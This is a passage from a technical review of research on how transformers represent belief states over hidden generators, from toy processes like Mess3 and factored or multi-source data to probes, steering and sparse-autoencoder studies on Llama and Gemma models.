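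The transformer must still turn constrained beliefs into correct ones. After attention, it applies a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) to each position separately. This is enough because a token's contribution depends on how far back it is, so different histories mostly lead to different sums, and the MLP can move each sum to the right place. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the MLP stretches some regions of the constrained fractal and compresses others until it matches the geometry of correct beliefs. They have no formula for this part of the computation.

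For Mess3, attention adds up the evidence in parallel and the MLP corrects the sum, which largely resolves the puzzle. A team at a 2025 hackathon found that this account fails for random-random-XOR. The team trained its own four-layer transformer on that process and again recovered the 36 beliefs from the combined layers. But when the team put the process into Piotrowski and colleagues' formula, the correction for every token before the current one was zero.

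In the random-random-XOR process, a single earlier bit reveals nothing about where in the cycle the generator is now. The evidence lies entirely in combinations of bits, such as whether a third bit equals the XOR of the two before it, so adding up separate contributions from each bit can't recover the position. The network had nevertheless learned to predict the process well. In its last layer, attention faded with distance and vectors clustered loosely by token, which looked a little like the Mess3 mechanism. The team described these signs as preliminary, and how a transformer computes beliefs for this process remains unknown. Evidence in language often depends on combinations too, so random-random-XOR is probably more relevant to language than Mess3 is.

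### Beliefs that aren't percentages

In all of these experiments the smallest generator was an HMM, and a researcher could read each coordinate as the probability of a hidden state. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) studies processes whose smallest generator is not an HMM, so a researcher can't read the coordinates this way. The word "quantum" refers only to the mathematics of that generator. The data are ordinary sequences of tokens and the networks run on ordinary computers.

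An HMM's states exclude one another, so certainty about each one corresponds to a separate corner of a simplex. A qubit has a continuous range of definite states, and most pairs of them are neither identical nor fully distinct. Beliefs about a qubit fill a ball, and every point on the ball's surface represents certainty about one definite state.

Riechers and colleagues cover both cases with a generalised HMM. The update rule has the same form as before, with one matrix per token and a rescaling after each step. But the entries of the vectors and matrices can be any real numbers, including negative ones, as long as no sequence of tokens gets a negative probability.

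The Bloch Walk process emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. A single qubit can generate it, but no finite HMM can. An observer's belief is a point in a flat disc of radius one, with coordinates u and v. With the experiment's settings, the next token is a 0 with probability ¼(1 + 0.27v) and a 1 with probability ¼(1 − 0.27v). The probabilities of 2 and 3 depend on u in the same way. The observer starts at the centre of the disc, where all four tokens are equally likely. After a 1, v becomes −0.27, and the probability that the next token is also a 1 rises from 25% to about 27%.

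The Moon process comes from earlier work in physics. No HMM with finitely many states can generate it, nor can any finite quantum system, but a three-dimensional generalised HMM can. The belief states for this process lie along curved shapes that give it its name.

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. They fitted linear maps from the activations to the beliefs of the smallest generator, then compared the angles between pairs of the generator's beliefs with the angles between the same pairs recovered from the activations. The angles matched almost exactly, with an R² of at least 0.99 for all three processes in both transformers and LSTMs. Untrained networks gave poor fits. The agreement between such different architectures is good evidence that the geometry comes from the data.

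For comparison, Riechers and colleagues tried to fit an ordinary HMM that uses only the last three tokens, and the R² was between 0.42 and 0.56 for Bloch Walk and 0.36 for Moon. They conclude that networks use the most compact description of the data, even when that description is quantum or more general.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The comparison HMM treats many pairs of histories as either identical or completely unrelated, so a network that represents similar predictions with similar activations would fit that HMM badly whether or not it had learned anything like a qubit.

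Bloch Walk also has the same weakness as Mess3, because both u and v can be calculated from the next-token probabilities. Those probabilities stay close to ¼, and a logarithm is almost linear over such a narrow range. Any network that predicts Bloch Walk well must therefore contain both coordinates in nearly linear form just before its output. This makes the good fit in the final layers of a well-trained network close to inevitable, so the fit doesn't show that the network represents anything beyond what it needs to predict the next token.

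Still, if networks do tend to learn compact descriptions, that would help with the problem that large models have too few dimensions to hold a full belief over an HMM's states. Simplex expects that the more general kind of belief could save a lot of space in the residual stream.

They would also make the beliefs harder to read. After a 1 in Bloch Walk, a perfect probe outputs −0.27 for v, which can't be the probability of a hidden state because it is negative. The axes are also partly conventional. The geometry is unique only up to a linear transformation, so different axes would give different numbers for the same belief. And because the disc has no corners, there is no short list of possible situations to identify and label.

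Riechers and colleagues point out that each of these vectors implies a probability for every possible continuation, even when it isn't a distribution over hidden states. Someone who knew the matrices could use u and v to calculate the chance that the next ten tokens will contain a 3. If large models use representations of this kind, a researcher who wants to find the probability a model assigns to a situation would first have to specify how that situation affects the text that follows.

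## What happens when the data has many parts and many sources?

The generators in the experiments so far were small enough for a network to track in full, but the process that generates ordinary text is not. At any point in a novel, the plot, the speaker, the mood and the unfinished sentence can each be in many states. Suppose a generator has N independent parts with three hidden states each. There are 3ᴺ combinations of states, so a belief over them takes 3ᴺ − 1 numbers, which is 242 for five parts and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Keeping a separate belief about each part takes only two numbers per part, or 2N, which is ten for five parts and forty for twenty.

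Text also comes from many sources. A forum thread and an instruction manual follow different rules, and a reader has to work out which one they are reading. All the parts are active at once, but only one source produces a given text, so the two cases lead to different belief geometries.

### When separate beliefs lose nothing

Keeping a separate belief about each part saves space because it leaves out the correlations between parts. For example, two observers might have different beliefs about two parts with two states each. One thinks all four combinations are equally likely. The other is sure that the parts are in the same state but has no idea which. Both give each state of each part a probability of ½, so their separate beliefs are identical, even though only the second observer knows that the parts match.

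Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, work out when this loss does not occur. They treat each token as a bundle of sub-tokens, one from each part. The parts are conditionally independent if the probability of any combined move is the product of the probabilities of the separate moves. For two parts, the update before rescaling is then

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂

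where η₁ and η₂ are the beliefs about the parts, T₁ and T₂ are the matrices for their sub-tokens, and ⊗ means taking every product of an entry on the left with an entry on the right. If the observer's beliefs about the parts start out independent, they stay independent after every token. The observer can update each part with its own sub-token and recover the joint belief at any time by multiplying.

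The parts may still influence each other. One part's output can determine which rules the next part follows, as long as that output is visible in the token, because the observer then knows which rules apply.

With two parts of two states each, the independent beliefs form a curved surface inside the tetrahedron of all joint beliefs. Keeping only the separate beliefs about each part flattens that surface into a square without merging any of its points, but it does merge joint beliefs that lie off the surface.

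### Five parts in one network

To see which form networks learn, the researchers built a generator from three copies of Mess3 and two of Bloch Walk, the qubit process. Mess3 emits one of three sub-tokens and Bloch Walk one of four, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible bundles. Each bundle became a single token with an arbitrary number, and nothing in the data labeled it as having five components. A start-of-sequence marker brought the vocabulary to 433.

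Linear probes on the trained transformer recovered the beliefs about all five parts. The probes would also work on a joint representation, since the separate beliefs can be computed from it linearly, so the number of dimensions in use is stronger evidence of which form the network learned. A joint representation can vary in 242 dimensions, and the researchers calculate that 136 of them would account for 95% of its variation. A factored representation, which tracks each part in its own subspace, needs ten. In the trained network, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation. The network used few dimensions even when its residual stream had 480, far more than the joint form requires. When the parts formed a chain, with each part's rules depending on the outputs of the parts before it, the figure was ten.

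The researchers also tested whether each part has its own separate subspace. They varied the sub-tokens of one part while holding the other four fixed, and recorded the directions in which the activations moved. The five parts used a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately and 12 when all the varied data was measured together, so their subspaces overlapped very little. During training, the two main directions for each part also became nearly perpendicular to those for every other part.

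Some factoring near the output is to be expected whatever the rest of the network does. The network's final scores are logarithms of probabilities, up to a constant, so when a token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, its score is a sum of five terms, one for each part. The researchers counted dimensions at the output of the last layer, where computing these scores requires a factored form. Their result for the token embeddings, the vectors the network starts with, is harder to explain this way. After training, the embeddings used about 12 dimensions, which matches two for each Mess3 part and three for each Bloch Walk part, and they grouped the 432 tokens by their sub-tokens.

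As in the earlier experiments with Mess3 and Bloch Walk, each part's belief corresponds one to one with the probabilities of its next sub-token. The experiment therefore shows that the network separates the parts, but not that it predicts anything beyond the next token.

### Factoring when it costs accuracy

In further experiments, the researchers deliberately broke the independence by replacing the whole token, with some probability, with a random one. Each token is then informative about either every part or none, and an observer can't tell which, so the beliefs about the parts become correlated.

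Tracking each part separately can lose information about how the parts are related. Suppose two parts are each independently equally likely to be in state 0 or 1, and a report on both is accurate half the time and random otherwise. If the report is "0 and 0", the probability that both parts are in state 0 is 62.5%. Each part on its own has a 75% probability of being in state 0, and multiplying these two probabilities gives only about 56%.

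The researchers tried eight noise levels, affecting from none to half of all tokens. At every level, the transformers first settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With noise of 5% or less, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they slowly added dimensions and predicted better as a result, so the early factored form had limited their accuracy.

The paper's abstract exists in two versions. One attributes the result to an inductive bias, a built-in tendency of the network towards factoring. The other reports only that networks gradually expand their dimensions to recover accuracy. This more cautious wording seems right, because simple solutions might come first for another reason. Boix-Adsera, Littwin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* that the change in a transformer's weights during training tends to start out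 low-dimensional and gain dimensions step by step. They proved this for a simplified transformer with small initial weights, and saw it in some realistic ones. A network that learns this way would pass through a low-dimensional stage on almost any data. That doesn't explain why the networks paused at ten dimensions in particular, though most of the easy gains in prediction may simply run out there.

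The result was weaker in recurrent networks. Probes recovered all five parts from every network tested. In a simple recurrent network with 32 dimensions, ten accounted for 95% of the variation, as in the transformers, but a network with 64 dimensions needed about 16. LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of recurrent network, also needed more than ten at 32 dimensions. All of them were still closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one.

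If large models factor too, the problem of size becomes much less severe. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues argue that frontier models are under extreme pressure to factor, since they could not otherwise fit much of the world into their activations. That pressure exists, but it favours any form of compression, not just factoring. Factoring is lossless only when the parts are conditionally independent, and nobody has shown that this is true of the parts of ordinary text.

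### Working out which source is active

Data is nonergodic when it comes from several sources but each sequence comes from only one. A source can be anything that is fixed for a whole text, such as its author, its language, or whether it comes from a test or from real use.

The simplest case has two coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40% of the time. Someone picks one at random and flips it repeatedly, and an observer sees only the results. After h heads and t tails, Bayes' rule gives coin A the weight

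w(A) = ½ · 0.8ʰ · 0.2ᵗ / (½ · 0.8ʰ · 0.2ᵗ + ½ · 0.4ʰ · 0.6ᵗ)

Heads are twice as likely from coin A as from coin B, so each head doubles the odds in favour of A. Tails are a third as likely from A as from B, so each tail divides those odds by three. Starting from even odds, two heads raise the weight of A to 80%, and a tail then lowers it to 57%. To predict the next flip, the observer averages the two coins' chances of heads, weighted by these percentages. After two heads, the chance of a third is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 72%.

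The numerator contains only facts about coin A. As Ray and colleagues stress, the coins affect each other only through the denominator, which makes the weights add up to one. The same holds for sources with hidden states of their own. To combine several HMMs into one nonergodic generator, Ray and colleagues pool all their hidden states and set the probability of moving from one source to another to zero. The observer's belief then consists of a separate belief about each source's hidden states, computed as if that source were the only one and multiplied by that source's weight.

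For example, suppose there are two Mess3 sources with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The observer's belief about the three states is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) if the first source is the true one, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) if the second is. Multiplying each by its source's weight gives the full belief, (0.42, 0.14, 0.14, 0.03, 0.24, 0.03). When the next token arrives, the observer multiplies each weight by the probability its source had given that token, then rescales the results to sum to 1, so the source that predicted the token better gains weight. If the first source had given the token 50% and the second 25%, the weight of the first rises from 70% to 82%.

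The three numbers for one source therefore trace out that source's usual triangle of beliefs, shrunk in proportion to its weight. These triangles, stacked from full size down to a point, form a cone. As evidence for one source builds up, the beliefs move towards the wide end of its cone and towards the tip of the other source's cone. Ray and colleagues call this telescoping.

Adding sources takes far fewer dimensions than adding parts. Two sources with three states each take five dimensions, and K such sources take 3K − 1. But a language model's training data could contain millions of sources, many of them nearly alike, and a separate cone for each would not fit either. In some cases, a few numbers can replace the cones. If a coin's bias could take any value, representing each value separately would require infinitely many cones, but the counts of heads and tails contain everything needed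 to predict later flips. Ray and colleagues leave open whether networks store such beliefs or compute them from running tallies.

### Two Mess3 sources in one network

Ray and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on two Mess3 sources with different settings. Each sequence came from one of the two, with equal probability, and ran for 127 tokens after the start marker. Both sources use the same three tokens, so no single token identifies the source. The network had to infer the source from the order of the tokens while also tracking the hidden state.

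A linear probe recovered the full weighted belief on contexts not used in the fit, with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. The untrained score is unsurprisingly well above zero, because much of a Mess3 belief depends on the last few tokens and even random weights pass along some information about them. The plotted activations formed the two cones. When Ray and colleagues kept only contexts that clearly favoured one source, the activations filled fewer dimensions and the other source's cone collapsed to its tip.

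In this experiment, the next-token probabilities have only two dimensions while the belief has five, which avoids the main weakness of the single Mess3 process. Two contexts can give the same odds for the next token and still differ in which source is probably active, and so in what will follow later. This result and the random-random-XOR result are the best evidence so far that training a model to predict the next token leads it to represent the more distant future.

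A regression from the next-token probabilities alone would be a better comparison than an untrained network, because it would show how much of the 0.985 depends on the other three dimensions. If the next-token probabilities already capture most of the variation in the beliefs, a high R² is less impressive. Ray and colleagues show that a small region of next-token predictions can correspond to widely separated beliefs, but they don't quantify this.

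The result also depends on the size of the network's initial weights. The geometry appears most cleanly when they are small, and Ray and colleagues set them well below their software's default. They suggest that small weights put the network in the "rich" regime, where training builds new internal features, rather than the "lazy" regime, where training only slightly adjusts the features the network started with. If this is correct, the data alone doesn't determine the final geometry, and two models that predict equally well could differ in how easy their beliefs are to read.

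### Why models learn from their context

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. Riechers and colleagues argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that this ability needs no special explanation. They define in-context learning as a fall in loss over the course of a context. The lowest achievable average loss at each position is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given all the earlier ones. A network that has learned its data well comes close to this limit at every position. When the statistics of the data don't depend on position, the limit can't rise as the context grows, so a well-trained network's loss falls wherever earlier tokens help predict the next one.

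How long a model can keep learning from the context depends on the data. For a single biased coin, there is nothing to learn. For a process whose only rule is that two 1s never occur in a row, one token is enough. With many sources, learning can continue as long as the source is uncertain. If the sources are tasks, the examples in a prompt are evidence about which task is active.

Riechers and colleagues tested this with bags of coins. In a version that Simplex describes, the bag holds 29 coins, whose chances of heads run from 1/30 to 29/30 in equal steps. Each training sequence comes from one coin. The researchers then ran the trained network on sequences from coin 15, the fair one.

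On a fair coin, the network's predictions get worse before they get better. Before the first flip, the biases cancel out and the best prediction is 50% heads. That is also the best prediction for a fair coin, with a loss of exactly 1 bit. If the first flip is heads, coins biased towards heads gain weight and the formula gives a 66% chance of another heads, even though the coin is fair. The expected loss rises to about 1.07 bits after one flip and peaks at about 1.09 after three, then falls slowly back towards 1 as the heads and tails even out. The trained transformers followed the predicted curves closely. With more coins in training, the rise was larger and the recovery slower.

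A network trained only on the fair coin would not have made this mistake. A model's performance on one task in context therefore depends on all the other tasks in its training data, even irrelevant ones. Averaged over all the coins, though, the loss falls from the start. With a very large number of coins, the average loss after ℓ flips exceeds its eventual minimum by roughly 1/(2ℓ) in natural-log units, so doubling the context roughly halves the excess.

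Researchers have seen power laws of this kind in language models. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't establish the cause. Language has both nested grammar and many sources, and nested grammar can produce a power law even with a single source.

Sources that differ in vocabulary are easier to tell apart. In another experiment, half the sequences mentioned a "Mr. Dursley" and half a "Mr. Wonka", surrounded by filler words, so the first surname identified the source. Transformers often solve such problems with induction heads, which are attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever came after it. The transformer's training loss changed suddenly, which other researchers have linked to the formation of these heads. A recurrent network showed a similar change and reached nearly the same final loss, although it has no attention and so can't contain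 an induction head. Predicting this data well requires identifying the source, and induction heads are one way to do that.

The coin results concern loss, which depends only on a network's outputs, so any network that predicts well enough will match the curve, however it arranges its activations. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* presents a Bayesian model that almost perfectly predicts what transformers output throughout training, without access to their weights. The model blends two strategies. One assumes that the current task is among those seen in training, and the other that it comes from the wider distribution behind them. For the coins, the first would assume one of 29 possible biases and the second a continuous range. The coin experiments therefore support the claim that networks behave as if they weighed up sources, while the probe on the two Mess3 sources suggests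 that the weight given to each source can be read from a network's activations.

Riechers and colleagues' argument also covers only contexts like those in the training data, because low training loss doesn't determine what the network will do outside that distribution. Even within the distribution, the transformers in the coin experiments needed a start marker to match the predicted loss on the first few flips.

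### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

According to Simplex, people usually justify sparse autoencoders (SAEs) by imagining an ideal network with room for every concept to have its own direction, at right angles to all the others and mostly switched off. They then treat a real network as a compressed version of the ideal one.

Belief geometries don't fit this picture. The beliefs about a Mess3 process fill a two-dimensional triangle, and both dimensions vary at nearly every token. The directions from the centre to the corners aren't at right angles, and wouldn't be in a larger network either, because contexts with similar futures should have similar activations. In the five-part network, every part is always active, so there is no sparsity at the level of parts.

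Having many sources does make the activations somewhat sparse. Once the context has ruled out most sources, the activations should lie in the subspaces of the few that remain. Ray and colleagues therefore expect "sparse dense subspaces", meaning that few subspaces are active at a time but the activations use every dimension of each active one. They add that this sparsity develops gradually, because many sources are still plausible early in a text.

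An SAE can still reconstruct a triangle of beliefs by assigning different directions to different regions of it. A person inspecting the dictionary would then see separate features, each active on its own set of contexts, even though the network has a single belief that varies continuously. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues suggest that belief geometries might also explain the known oddity that some SAE directions are active on a large share of inputs.

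Regrouping an SAE's directions may still make its output usable. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) trained a small transformer on data from a five-part generator with 432 tokens, sorted the SAE's directions into groups that each share a low-dimensional subspace, and fitted a simplex to each group. Without using the correct beliefs, the method found all five parts and the right number of dimensions for each. The average R² was 0.61, so the method recovered the outline of each belief but missed much of the detail, even though the data was built to have exactly the structure the method was designed to find.

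*Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) reports that Fel and colleagues have developed "block-sparse featurizers", which describe activations as a sum of a few low-dimensional shapes instead of single directions. The paper also reports that, in the pretrained language models it examines, the subspaces for different variables aren't at right angles and share some information, which is a reason to expect more difficulty outside toy data.

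## Have belief states been found in large language models?

Nobody can compute the correct beliefs for ordinary text, so some researchers give a model artificial or partly artificial text, for which they can calculate the correct beliefs. Others use more natural text and compare the activations with a weaker standard, such as the model's own answers to questions. The more natural the text, the harder it is to tell whether a structure in the activations is a belief state.

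### Lists of random numbers

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave lists of random numbers to Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained language model. Each list came from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a fixed mean and standard deviation. With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, for example, about two thirds of the numbers fall between 400 and 600. The model has a separate token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so the researchers could plot its next-token probabilities as a curve and compare it with the true distribution.

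The hidden situation here is the mean and the spread, which stay the same for a whole list, like the source in nonergodic data. The researchers know their true values. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions were close to the true bell curve. By then at least 900 of the 1,000 possible numbers had not appeared, so the model couldn't simply have been repeating the frequencies in the list. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that it starts with a bias towards bell curves.

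They then applied principal component analysis to the residual stream at the commas, where the model predicts the next number. Lists with a spread of 100 and means from 300 to 700 lay along a smooth curve. Lists with a mean of 500 and spreads from 20 to 200 lay along another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. Sarfati and colleagues call these curves belief manifolds. A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. They found similar shapes in other small models from three families.

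These curves show only part of a belief geometry. After 100 numbers with a spread of 100, an ideal observer knows the mean to within about 10. Each point on the first curve therefore represents a nearly certain belief, like a corner of a simplex. The curve doesn't show how the model represents uncertainty about whether the mean is 300 or 700.

The bend is also compatible with the idea that models store probabilities linearly. In a simplex, each corner represents certainty in one hypothesis, and the point halfway between the corners for "the mean is 300" and "the mean is 700" represents even odds between the two. Certainty that the mean is 500 is a different belief with its own corner, so a path through the corners for 300, 500 and 700 has to bend.

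Sarfati and colleagues steered the model by moving the average activation for a mean of 300 in a straight line towards the average for 700. When the mean of the model's predictions reached 500, their spread had grown well beyond 100. When the researchers instead followed the curve through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100. An even mixture of the two original bell curves has a mean of 500 and a spread of about 224. The spread therefore grew, as it would if the straight line passed through mixtures, but Sarfati and colleagues don't compare the steered predictions with a mixture.

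The steering test used activations from the last layer, just before the output. It shows how those activations correspond to predictions, but it provides little evidence about whether earlier computations depend on the belief.

The bend also affects probes. A set of probes that chose between nine possible means was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs of means further from those values. Reading the mean over its whole range takes several probes, each tuned to one part of the curve.

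In the most informative test, the mean of the numbers changed suddenly from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. The mean of the model's predictions moved quickly to the new value. Their spread widened, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations moved from the region for a mean of 300, through a region of high uncertainty, and settled in the region for a mean of 700.

An ideal observer who assumes that all the numbers come from one bell curve would react far more slowly. Even 300 numbers after the change, it would estimate the mean at about 392 and the spread at about 196, because the 1,000 earlier numbers would still outweigh the new ones. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't behave like this observer. It might instead behave like an observer who expects the source to change occasionally, which would be sensible for a model trained on ordinary text.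 When the researchers alternated between the two means ten times, the model adapted faster after each change, as such an observer would.

So even for a list of random numbers, the correct belief depends on which generator the model expects, and no one knows which one that is. The toy experiments didn't have this problem because the researchers trained the networks on a known generator.

A researcher outside the team has since reproduced the curves, the response to the sudden change and the difference between straight and curved steering. The only result the researcher couldn't reproduce was how accurately one can construct a probe for an intermediate mean from the probes on either side. Even with the team's own code, the constructed probes were much less similar to the trained ones than the published figures. The main findings don't depend on this result.

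Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) used HMM sequences as prompts in a related study, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. The study is mainly relevant to whether models use the information that probes find.

### Problems stated in words

Later in 2026, researchers tested larger models on problems that they could describe in a prompt and solve exactly. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to test nine openly available models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, or weights. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, an observer who has seen k heads in n tosses should assign a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next toss.

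Two beliefs can give the same prediction but respond differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 should both give the next head a probability of 50%. After one more head, the first should move to 60% and the second to only 51%. Li and colleagues therefore measured both the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, and its weight, which is the number of new tosses that the prediction is worth. To measure the weight, they added new tosses to the prompt, usually sixteen, and recorded how far the prediction moved.

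The nine models saw the same 64 tosses in two forms, as a full sequence of heads and tails and as a sentence giving the totals. An ideal observer would give both forms a weight of 64. The models gave the sequence weights between 20 and 53, and the totals weights between 9 and 151. At a weight of 9, the old tosses count for about half as much as sixteen new ones, and at 151 they count for more than nine times as much. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest.

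The predictions also depended on how the researchers asked for them, whereas an ideal observer would derive every answer from one belief. When Llama-3.1-8B continued a sequence of 64 tosses, its predictions followed the proportion of heads fairly well, with a slope of 0.74, where 1 is perfect tracking. When the three smallest models instead estimated how many heads would come up in the next hundred tosses, their answers barely followed the same sequence, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32.

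Li and colleagues conclude that these models keep an answer without the evidence behind it, and reread the text to work out its weight again. This is consistent with the theorems about belief states, since a transformer can look back at its whole context. When a model wrote out the totals in its reasoning before answering, the weight rose to between 58 and 67 for both forms. The answers followed the written totals even when the totals were wrong.

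A probe that perfectly recovers a model's current estimate from its activations could still miss how easily new evidence would change that estimate. Li and colleagues steered two 8-billion-parameter models toward the answer that a long record of tosses would produce. Sixteen new tosses erased the effect, but a neutral passage of the same length did not.

The results don't refute the theory, though. Models are trained to predict text in which a sentence that reports totals may be mistaken or made up, so the best predictor of that text might treat the two forms differently. Li and colleagues also had only sampled answers, not activations, for the three largest models, which have 122 billion parameters or more. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, also works from answers but reaches a more favourable conclusion. Smolin infers a single degree of belief from a model's outputs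 and tests whether it predicts the model's responses to new prompts. The predictions are generally better for more capable models. This makes "belief" a useful description of how they behave, but it doesn't show what form the belief takes inside them.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, did look at activations, in a task with a richer hidden variable. A user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds. The hidden variable is how much the user cares about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Every choice rules out the preferences under which another flight would have been better, so the researchers could compute the exact belief after each round.

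The researchers compared three versions of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. The original version's recommendations matched those of an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. A version trained further on the user's actual choices matched 69% of the time, and one trained further on the ideal assistant's recommendations matched 84% of the time. Using linear probes, the researchers found no sign of the correct beliefs in the original model, but they found them in the middle layers of both trained versions. The probes were more accurate on the version trained on the ideal assistant's recommendations. When the researchers blended in activations typical of a particular preference, only that version changed its recommendations roughly as the new belief required.

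This fits the theory in one respect, since a model that performs no better than chance does not need the belief. It also shows that a model of this size can hold readable beliefs about a situation described in words. But these beliefs appeared only after training designed for the task, not after ordinary pretraining.

### A hidden ring planted in text

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* uses text closer to ordinary language while keeping a hidden variable with known values. Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while the author steered it by adding one of eight directions to its residual stream at every token. The author picked SAE directions that were unrelated in meaning and nearly at right angles to each other.

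A generator with eight states, arranged in a ring, determined which direction was active. At each token, the generator stays in its current state with probability 0.95 or moves to each of the two neighbouring states with probability 0.025, so it spends about 20 tokens in a state. The resulting documents look roughly like web text, and a reader would be unlikely to notice the ring. The author then trained a new transformer, the student model, with 110 million parameters on these documents alone, without giving it the directions or the states.

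The author could still compute the correct belief at every token, which is the belief of an ideal observer who knows the ring and has a copy of Gemma. The chance that state j produces a given token is the probability that Gemma assigns to that token, given the text so far, when steered in direction j. The observer multiplies this by the chance of moving to state j to get the entries of the usual token matrix, then applies the usual update rule. This is exact only if the steering influences later tokens solely through the visible text, so the author had Gemma process the earlier text again, without steering, before each new token.

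A linear probe on the student's best layer recovered the observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was the true one 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for the ideal observer. The fit is much looser than in the toy experiments, where R² was often above 0.95, but the student had to infer everything from text that the hidden variable influenced only faintly. Each token carried about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about that variable (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

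Much of this score doesn't depend on learning the ring. A control model was trained on text with the same eight directions and the same chance of staying in the same state, but with jumps to any of the other seven states. On the ring documents, it reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52%. It could recognise which direction was active, and after enough tokens in one state, the correct belief requires nothing more. The ring therefore contributes the remaining 0.08 of R².

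As a check, the two models were compared only on the part of each document before the first change of state. There, knowing the ring doesn't help even the ideal observer, and the two models scored the same. This is good evidence that the student combined its knowledge of how the states change with the evidence in the text, which distinguishes a belief update from recognising a style.

The author also tested whether the eight states themselves form a ring in the activations. The geometry of beliefs doesn't imply one, since the corners of a simplex are all equally far apart. The author averaged the student's activations over all the tokens in each state and plotted the eight averages along their two main directions. The averages formed a ring, with the states in the right order.

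That ring was misleading. Just after the generator moves from state 2 to state 3, the activations still carry traces of the text from state 2. Because the previous state is always a neighbour, the average for state 3 includes traces of both state 2 and state 4. This pulls each average towards its neighbours, which is enough to produce a ring in the plot even if the model doesn't represent one. When the author used only tokens from before the first change of state, the ring disappeared.

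The circle reappeared in a more careful search. The author looked for any plane in which the eight averages lie in order around a circle, and found one that accounts for 38% of the variation between them. To check whether this was luck, the author fitted a circle to each of the 2,520 possible orders of eight states around a ring. The true order fitted best, whereas in the control models it ranked somewhere in the middle.

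The ranking is hard to explain by chance, but the ring is weak. Eight averages can differ in seven dimensions, and a fitted circle uses two of them, so a circle through the states in a random order accounts for 29% of the variation on average. The true order accounts for 38%. The author thinks the ring is weak because ordinary features of language take up most of the residual stream. The study included no intervention, so it is unknown whether the student uses the ring or the beliefs.

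Planting the variable made the correct answer known but the experiment somewhat less realistic. The results show that a transformer can learn to track a hidden Markov variable in text that resembles English, but not that English contains such variables or that a model trained on ordinary text tracks them.

### Emotions in short stories

To study a variable that nobody planted, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories. A language model wrote the stories, so they are simpler than most fiction. After each sentence, the researchers asked Llama to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. They averaged the eleven possible ratings, weighting each by the probability Llama gave it, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1.

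Separately, they recorded the activations at the end of each sentence without asking about emotions. Linear probes on these activations predicted the ratings for new stories, with a typical error of 0.09. *Meandering on Manifolds*, by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the work, gives this result as the reason for trusting the ratings. If the activations predict the ratings before anyone has asked for them, the model must already have been tracking something relevant.

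The emotions also had a similar arrangement in the ratings and the activations. The researchers made a two-dimensional map of the emotions from each, then measured the distance between every pair of emotions on both maps. The two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.92, and they also resembled distances from human ratings of emotion words. As a story went on, its activations moved across the activation map, for instance from a happy region to a sad one and back.

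Steering the activations towards one emotion also changed the ratings for others. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Emotions closer together on the map tended to affect each other more. When the researchers steered a single layer along a probe's direction, later layers cancelled the change, so they had to steer seven layers at once. Steering along the difference between average activations worked at one layer.

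The study has no ideal observer to compare the model with, because nobody knows how sad a story should seem to a good predictor after its third sentence. The researchers could compare the activations only with the model's own reports. Agreement between the two shows that the reports have a basis in the activations, but not that the model updates correctly or holds probabilities over the states of a generator.

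The ratings also conflate how sad a story seems with how uncertain the model is. A model that is confident a story is moderately sad and a model that splits its probability between "not sad at all" and "as sad as possible" can both have an average rating of 5. Bigelow and colleagues define a belief state as a distribution over concepts, but an average discards the distribution's width. The probes therefore recover something closer to the story's apparent mood than to the model's confidence about it.

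The researchers also tested a set of unrelated concepts, chosen to have no natural structure. The probes were almost as accurate for these, with an error of 0.11, but the correlation between distances dropped to 0.71 and steering became less precise. Accurate probes seem easy to obtain for many concepts that a model can rate, so the relationships between concepts are the more distinctive finding.

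### Searching Gemma without labels

In all of these studies, the researchers chose a variable first. Levinson instead searched Gemma-2-9B for belief geometries without deciding in advance what they would represent. The search used the method that had recovered the outlines of five beliefs in a small transformer, but this time on web text, with no correct beliefs for comparison.

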